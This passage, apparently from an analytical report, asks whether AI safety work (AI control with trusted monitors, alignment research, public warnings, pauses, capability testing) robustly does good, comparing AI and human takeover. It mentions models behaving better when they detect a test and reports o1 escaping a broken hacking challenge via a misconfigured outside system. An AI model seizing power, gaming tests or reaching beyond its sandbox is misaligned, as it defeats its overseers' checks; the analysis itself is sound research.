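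That argument is weaker if most human-controlled futures also miss the target. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of the future if we survive. With an 80% chance of surviving and a future worth 10% of the best possible, the result is 8%. Raising the chance of survival to 90% adds one percentage point, while doubling the value of the future adds eight. If takeover counts as not surviving, preventing it is still good in this model, but only because the model defines "not surviving" as reaching a future worth almost nothing.

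Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, doubts that AI-controlled futures would be so empty. He expects that AI systems will learn concepts humans recognise, and that developers will train them towards broadly good goals. He found the models of early 2025 kinder and more honest than most people. But he worries that future systems will train mostly on tasks like writing software. They might then care about finishing on schedule and using resources well, and fill the future with things of little value to us.

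An AI that seized power would also be atypical, because a takeover would be evidence that training had failed. Suppose moral values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for humans, and mean 1 and standard deviation 3 for AI systems. If only those below −1 would seize power, the average human who did so would score about −1.5 and the average AI about −2.8, even though the average AI overall has better values than the average human. Davidson thinks this overstates the danger, because seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on having bad long-term goals.

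Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* noted that someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs to compare the average human-controlled world with the average AI-controlled one instead. The commenter did not know which of those would be better.

If AI systems can have good lives, an AI-controlled future might be valuable for their sake. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to give significant probability to the claim that some AIs already have wellbeing, and there could soon be millions of them. A billion humans with lives worth 100 units of welfare each have a total of 10¹¹ units, while a trillion AIs with lives worth 1 unit each have 10¹², so someone who ranks worlds only by total welfare would prefer the world of AIs. *Reframing AI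 Loss of Control* (2026) describes the growing influence of "AI successionists", who are open to AIs replacing humanity.

*Eigenism* (2026) resists this conclusion by valuing individuals for what they alone bring to a community. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member with the average amount they add across all orders in which the members could join. If a job is worth 10 units and any one of 1,000 identical agents could do it, each agent's share is 0.01. Creating many interchangeable AIs therefore adds little value. This approach rejects the view that welfare simply adds up, so it won't persuade someone who thinks each agent's happiness matters no matter how many others are like it.

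Moral status is also not a simple argument for control by AIs, because humans could create happy digital minds too, although they could also mistreat them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI who, according to the science of consciousness in the story, has experiences like those of a biological counterpart. Her treatment seems deeply wrong, and it is still worrying if there is some doubt about whether she is conscious. If humans keep control by treating billions of such minds this way, preventing an AI takeover could increase suffering.

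DiGiovanni illustrates a failure of outcome robustness by comparing space colonisation by humans with colonisation by misaligned AIs. He thinks it is unclear which would be better, because each category covers many possible futures that could differ systematically. The colonisers might meet aliens, for instance, or engage in acausal trade, where agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what the others will do. Davidson expects AI rulers to handle such problems more competently than humans, though humans who took advice from AI could do equally well.

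The comparison can still be possible when either outcome could be much better than the other. If a donor can justify valuing human colonisation between 5 and 10 and AI colonisation between −2 and 1, preventing a takeover is good on every value in those ranges. But she has to defend the limits, and the considerations that could push the values outside them are among the hardest to estimate. The argument from narrow targets gives her a reason to expect more value from human control, but she also needs a reason to think that human cruelty, the welfare of AIs and dealings with aliens won't outweigh it.

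### Permanent rule by a few people

The goal of preventing permanent rule by a few people avoids some of these difficulties, because humans would usually be in control either way. Many doubts about the values of AI systems then apply to both outcomes, which differ mostly in who would rule and whether anyone could correct their mistakes.

Davidson thinks the people most willing to seize control of the world are probably more selfish and callous than average. Some might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, motives he considers less likely in an AI. For someone who gives great weight to suffering, even a small chance of a sadistic ruler with advanced technology could be decisive. But Davidson also notes that a ruler with total security and plenty of everything has less to gain from hurting people.

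The case for preventing such a regime is weaker if the alternative is worse. Someone who expects free competition to end in a catastrophic war may prefer a stable ruler who prevents it, and someone who expects human expansion to spread suffering may prefer a ruler who keeps everyone on Earth. A donor can reject these views if she thinks societies that can correct their mistakes usually do better over time. History gives some support to that belief, but nobody has observed a society with centuries of advanced AI, or one in which a mistake could become permanent.

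## Whether AI safety actions achieve their aims without greater harm

A donor who accepts all three goals may still fund a project that lacks implementation robustness. DiGiovanni's examples come from AI safety work, which could raise the chance of an AI takeover by making AI companies complacent, or raise the chance of a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass destruction.

Four common kinds of AI safety work are alignment research, public warnings, attempts to slow development, and tests of what models can do. To see whether they work, it helps to assume the goals are worth achieving and compare taking each action with not taking it. DiGiovanni's case study instead varies both the value of the goals and the success of the work.

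### A case study of AI control

AI control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. DiGiovanni sorts the futures that such work might affect into four groups. The table gives his estimates, which he calls wild guesses. Changes in probability are in percentage points, and values are in arbitrary units.

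| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI settles space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

To get the total effect, he multiplies each change in probability by the value of that future and adds the results. He does this for three pairs of estimates, all within these ranges, and in each pair one total is positive and the other is negative.

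| What differs within the pair | Favourable estimate | Unfavourable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent human rule is worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The chance of AI rule falls by 0.5 points, or rises by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Benevolent humans rule in all the futures where the work prevents AI rule, or in a fifth of them | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the top row, the work lowers the chance of AI rule by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of benevolent human rule by 1 point. If AI rule is worth 0.7, the first change reduces expected value by 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, and the second increases it by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A slightly higher chance of malevolent human rule reduces it by another 0.0002.

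Someone who takes the goals for granted can discard the unfavourable estimate in that row, because it is based on AI rule being better than benevolent human rule. The other two rows are harder to dismiss, since benevolent rule has a value of 0.6 in them and AI rule a value of 0 or 0.1. In the bottom row, the work lowers the chance of AI rule on both estimates, but on one of them it does harm because preventing AI rule mostly leads to a worse outcome, valued at −0.2. With these values, the work does good only if benevolent humans end up in charge in more than 37.5% of the futures where it prevents AI rule.

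The result depends on the ranges, which are guesses. One reader found DiGiovanni too pessimistic, arguing that people have looked hard for ways such work could backfire and that their failure to find convincing ones is evidence against backfire. The reader also expected most projects to have little effect in either direction. A donor who agrees might lower her estimate of the possible increase in AI rule to almost nothing, which would resolve the problem in the middle row. She would still need a reason to think that preventing AI rule usually leads to something better.

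The six estimated totals average about −0.0016, but DiGiovanni chose them to show how the sign can change, so their average isn't evidence about which sign is more likely. His model also assumes that the work affects only which future comes about, not how good that future is. But AI control might also change how good the future is, for instance by setting lasting habits for how people treat AI systems.

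### Alignment research that makes AI more useful

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, so that fewer would try to seize power. But an AI that follows instructions well is also a better product. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more common. Companies then used the technique to turn language models into popular chatbots.

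*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple model by Joe Carlsmith for weighing the two effects. The safety range is the highest level of capability at which developers can keep AI systems safe, and the capability frontier is the level of the most capable existing systems. Danger arises when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. A discovery that extends the range by six months' worth of progress gives developers four more months of margin if it brings the frontier forward by two months, but leaves them with two months less if it brings the frontier forward by eight.

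Nobody has measured either figure for human feedback. Defenders can argue that the safety researchers hardly sped anything up, because companies wanted obedient models anyway and would soon have found a similar technique. If so, the researchers' work also had a smaller benefit, because companies would soon have gained the technique's safety advantages without it.

Usefulness is also part of why companies adopt safety techniques. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to use a technique with a low "safety tax", one that is easy to add and barely reduces the model's abilities. The paper's technique adds artificial texts to a model's training data and only marginally affects general capabilities. Work like this avoids much of the problem because developers can easily adopt it without getting a much more powerful product.

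The balance may get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that they could speed up work on both safety and capabilities, but that safety may benefit less because it is harder to measure. If so, capabilities could advance faster than the safeguards they require, and the net result could be harmful. Alignment research that makes AI a better research assistant would contribute to this gap.

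The main unintended harm is misuse, because an AI that reliably obeys is also valuable to someone who wants to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it "a contingent empirical question" whether alignment work makes misuse more likely, and doesn't recommend giving up on alignment. It suggests looking for methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. Methods from AI control are one candidate. It also recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the technique.

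*Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods could serve censors, also opposes halting alignment research. It cites reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, and argues that the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision. These are good reasons to want some alignment research, but they don't settle whether a particular technique is worth developing. A technique does more harm than good if it speeds up AI more than it extends the safety range. It also does more harm than good if a small group is more likely than an AI to seize power, and obedient AI is the main thing the group lacks.

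### Public warnings

People who warn about advanced AI usually hope to change policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that without large public pressure, US policy will probably favour faster development, because technology companies are powerful lobbyists and the Trump administration is sympathetic to them. It also cites evidence that campaigns can change policy by making the public care more about an issue.

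A warning can backfire by convincing people that advanced AI is possible and worth building. DiGiovanni thinks that early warnings may have helped create the leading AI companies and increased excitement about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this view some support in 2023 when he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, with getting many people interested in building it. Altman added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and had influenced the decision to start OpenAI. But nobody knows how much later these companies would have started without him, or how much worse prepared the world would have been.

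In *AMA*, the July 2026 question session, Ben West and DiGiovanni disagreed about what this history shows. DiGiovanni thought that most early advocates had considered their work robustly good. West guessed that most of them would have given a wide range of possible effects, with zero well within it. They also already knew of the danger. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the risk of drawing attention to a powerful idea. At a conference in 2015, someone told West that this risk made the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, more harmful than good. West concluded that people had misjudged the size of a known risk.

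DiGiovanni answered that a person can be very uncertain and still believe that an action is good in expectation. If a new consideration turns the expected value negative, the earlier judgement was not robust. He also attributed the misjudgement to partial unawareness, since people had known of the risk only vaguely.

West's distinction affects what people can do next, because they can study a risk they have named and try to reduce it, for example by briefing officials in private instead of advertising how powerful AI will become. They can't do anything so specific about a risk that nobody has conceived of. But even with a known risk, it can be unclear whether an action does more good than harm. If the evidence allows the harm from attracting new developers to be either half or twice the benefit from better policy, then warnings do net good on some estimates and net harm on others, even though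 nothing has been overlooked.

Another participant asked whether a good theory of movements that try to shape new technologies would help. DiGiovanni said that enough information and modelling could end cluelessness in principle, but he suspected that such a theory would not be enough. Even if it could predict events a few years ahead, he saw no reason to expect it to be as precise about the far future.

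AI companies already know that powerful AI is possible, so a new warning probably adds less to the race to build it than it would have in 2011, while many officials and voters still have something to learn from it. But the actions of a few listeners can outweigh those of all the others. Suppose a campaign leads 100 officials each to lower the chance of disaster by 0.001 percentage points, and one rich listener to found a company that raises it by 0.2 points. The campaign would then raise the chance of disaster by 0.1 points, even though it had the intended effect on almost everyone it reached.

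Warnings can also come too early. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most easily alarmed person raises any given alarm about AI first, while it is still wrong. People rightly dismiss it, and later they dismiss the same alarm again because they remember it as foolish. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

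Even written warnings about AI carry a risk, because developers train language models on what people write. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that discussion of AI in the training data can make a model more or less aligned, so many stories about deceptive AI may make deception slightly more likely. Developers can counter this by adding texts about AI that behaves well, so this risk is one of the easier ones to manage.

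The most serious unintended harm would come from governments. A government that believes AI could decide the next war may threaten a rival that is ahead in AI, or take powers over AI that it later abuses. Whether warnings do good or harm overall depends on whether they mainly influence people who will restrain AI developers or people who will compete with them.

### Slowing or pausing development

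People who favour a slowdown hope it will give safety research time to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* argues that developers who race spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers make less progress before the next level arrives. That time matters because much safety research consists of evaluating risks and checking whether existing models have the wrong goals. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work.

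This argument works best when all the leading developers slow down together. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the decisive system first. The chance of disaster is 20% if the careful one builds it and 40% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 30%. If only the careful developer stops, the risk rises to 40%. If both slow down and use the time to halve their risks, it falls to 15%.

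A company can avoid handing over its lead by promising to stop only if its rivals do. But if every company has that policy, each may wait for the others and carry on as before.

Critics of pauses also worry that AI will advance faster once a pause ends. Suppose AI would otherwise pass through four levels of capability in six months each. Developers pause for an extra year at the lowest level while computer chips keep improving, and then pass through each of the remaining levels in three months. Researchers have 27 months in total instead of 24, but only half as long at the three higher levels, where the systems are more dangerous. The pause helps if what they learn from weak models also applies to strong ones, and may do harm if it doesn't.

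A long delay in developing AI also does harm. In Bostrom's calculation, people die of ageing while they wait for AI that could have saved them. To enforce a slowdown, governments would need inspectors, control over the supply of chips and a way to punish violators. A group that wanted permanent power could use all of these, and a threat to punish another country could start a war.

The cases for and against a pause rest mostly on argument. A pause of a few weeks is too short to test them, because rivals may take months or years to catch up, and a stock of better chips may take as long to build up. Whether a pause would do more good than harm depends mainly on whether rivals would slow down too, which people can at least investigate in advance.

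### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Testers check AI models for abilities such as hacking, helping to make weapons, or deceiving a supervisor. A developer can then fix, restrict or withhold a model before it does damage. Test results also give governments firmer evidence to act on than predictions do.

The main danger is that a developer will release a model too widely because it passed a test. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and tests catch 70% of those. Without tests, the developer would release each model to a small group of users, where a dangerous one does a quarter of the damage it could do in general use. The expected damage is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the maximum. With tests, the developer withholds the models that fail and releases the rest to everyone. Dangerous models that pass make up 3% of all models, so the expected damage rises to 3%.

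In this example, testing reduces the damage only if the tests catch more than 75% of dangerous models. Testers may not know whether their tests catch that many, particularly if some models behave better when they detect a test.

Testing can also do harm directly. A hacking test requires the model to try to break into computers, and if the testers haven't sealed off the test properly, the model may reach other people's systems. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model, when given a broken hacking challenge, got the answer by using a misconfigured system outside the challenge that was part of the testers' own equipment. A more capable model can do more damage if a test is badly sealed.

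Defenders of testing have a strong case here. People usually discover an accident of this kind within days or months, and testers can then find the cause and correct it. Testers can also learn from one another's mistakes.

The results can help the wrong people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and that a published score gives rival developers something to beat. But if safety research lags because safety is hard to measure, better safety tests would remove part of the obstacle.

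### Saving money and learning more

Someone who distrusts all four kinds of action might prefer to save money, make a few well-chosen contacts, and do research but share it selectively, so that they or their successors can act later with better information. DiGiovanni accepts that this could help, but doubts that it is clearly better than doing nothing. Other donors might copy the decision to save and leave an urgent project without funds. Research into one plan might lead a person to try it when they would otherwise have done something better. Vinding replies that side effects weaken the case for such a strategy without removing it. This is more convincing here than it would be for a public campaign, because saving quietly changes the outside world much less. But the benefit is indirect and may never arrive, so small side effects could still outweigh it.

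### Which actions pass

An action passes a weak test if most of the models on a list favour it over not acting. It passes a strict test only if every admissible probability function does. The arguments about these actions suggest six models, each built around one mechanism:

- Attentive: companies and governments respond sensibly to evidence of danger.
- Replacement: a developer that slows down loses its lead to a less careful one.
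- Attraction: evidence that AI is powerful or useful brings in more money and rivals than caution.
- Misuse: the main danger is a small group of people with obedient AI.
- Reassurance: visible safety work leads people to take on more risk than it removes.
- Overreach: governments that gain power over AI use it to make their rule permanent.

Five of the six favour testing if the results stay confidential, and five favour each form of slowdown. Four favour public warnings. Only three favour alignment research that makes AI more useful, so it narrowly fails the weak test. Alignment research with little commercial value passes with four, because Attraction no longer counts against it.

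These results, like any count of models, depend on how the list is drawn up. If Attentive were split into two models, one about companies and one about governments, four of the seven models would support alignment research, and it would pass.

None of the actions passes the strict test if all six models are admissible. Doing nothing doesn't pass either, since Attentive counts against it, so maximality allows a donor to act or to do nothing. Redesigning an action to meet one objection can raise another. For example, a developer could avoid the objection from Reassurance by using tests only to delay releases and never to justify them. But it would then release its models later than its rivals, and Replacement would count against testing.

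Defenders can try to show that the unfavourable models are too implausible to include. This is most likely to work for actions whose effects appear soon, such as confidential testing. If a developer's records showed that it was no less cautious after its models passed, a donor could drop Reassurance for that developer, and testing would be favourable under every remaining model. DiGiovanni would answer that the list still omits possibilities nobody has thought of, and that any change in the course of AI has distant effects that could be good or bad. No AI safety action passes the strict test under his standard for admissible functions.

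| Action | How it could defeat its own aim | Main off-target harm | Models against it | Weak test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research that makes AI more useful | Speeds up AI more than it improves safety | Obedient AI helps a small group seize power | Attraction, Misuse, Reassurance | Fails | Fails |
| Public warnings | Bring new developers into the race | Governments threaten rivals or abuse new powers | Attraction, Overreach | Passes | Fails |
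| Slowdown by one company | A less careful rival takes the lead | People wait longer for medical benefits | Replacement | Passes | Fails |
| Slowdown enforced by governments | Progress is faster once the pause ends | Abuse of enforcement powers, or war | Overreach | Passes | Fails |
| Testing with confidential results | A passed test leads to a riskier release | Accidents during the tests | Reassurance | Passes | Fails |
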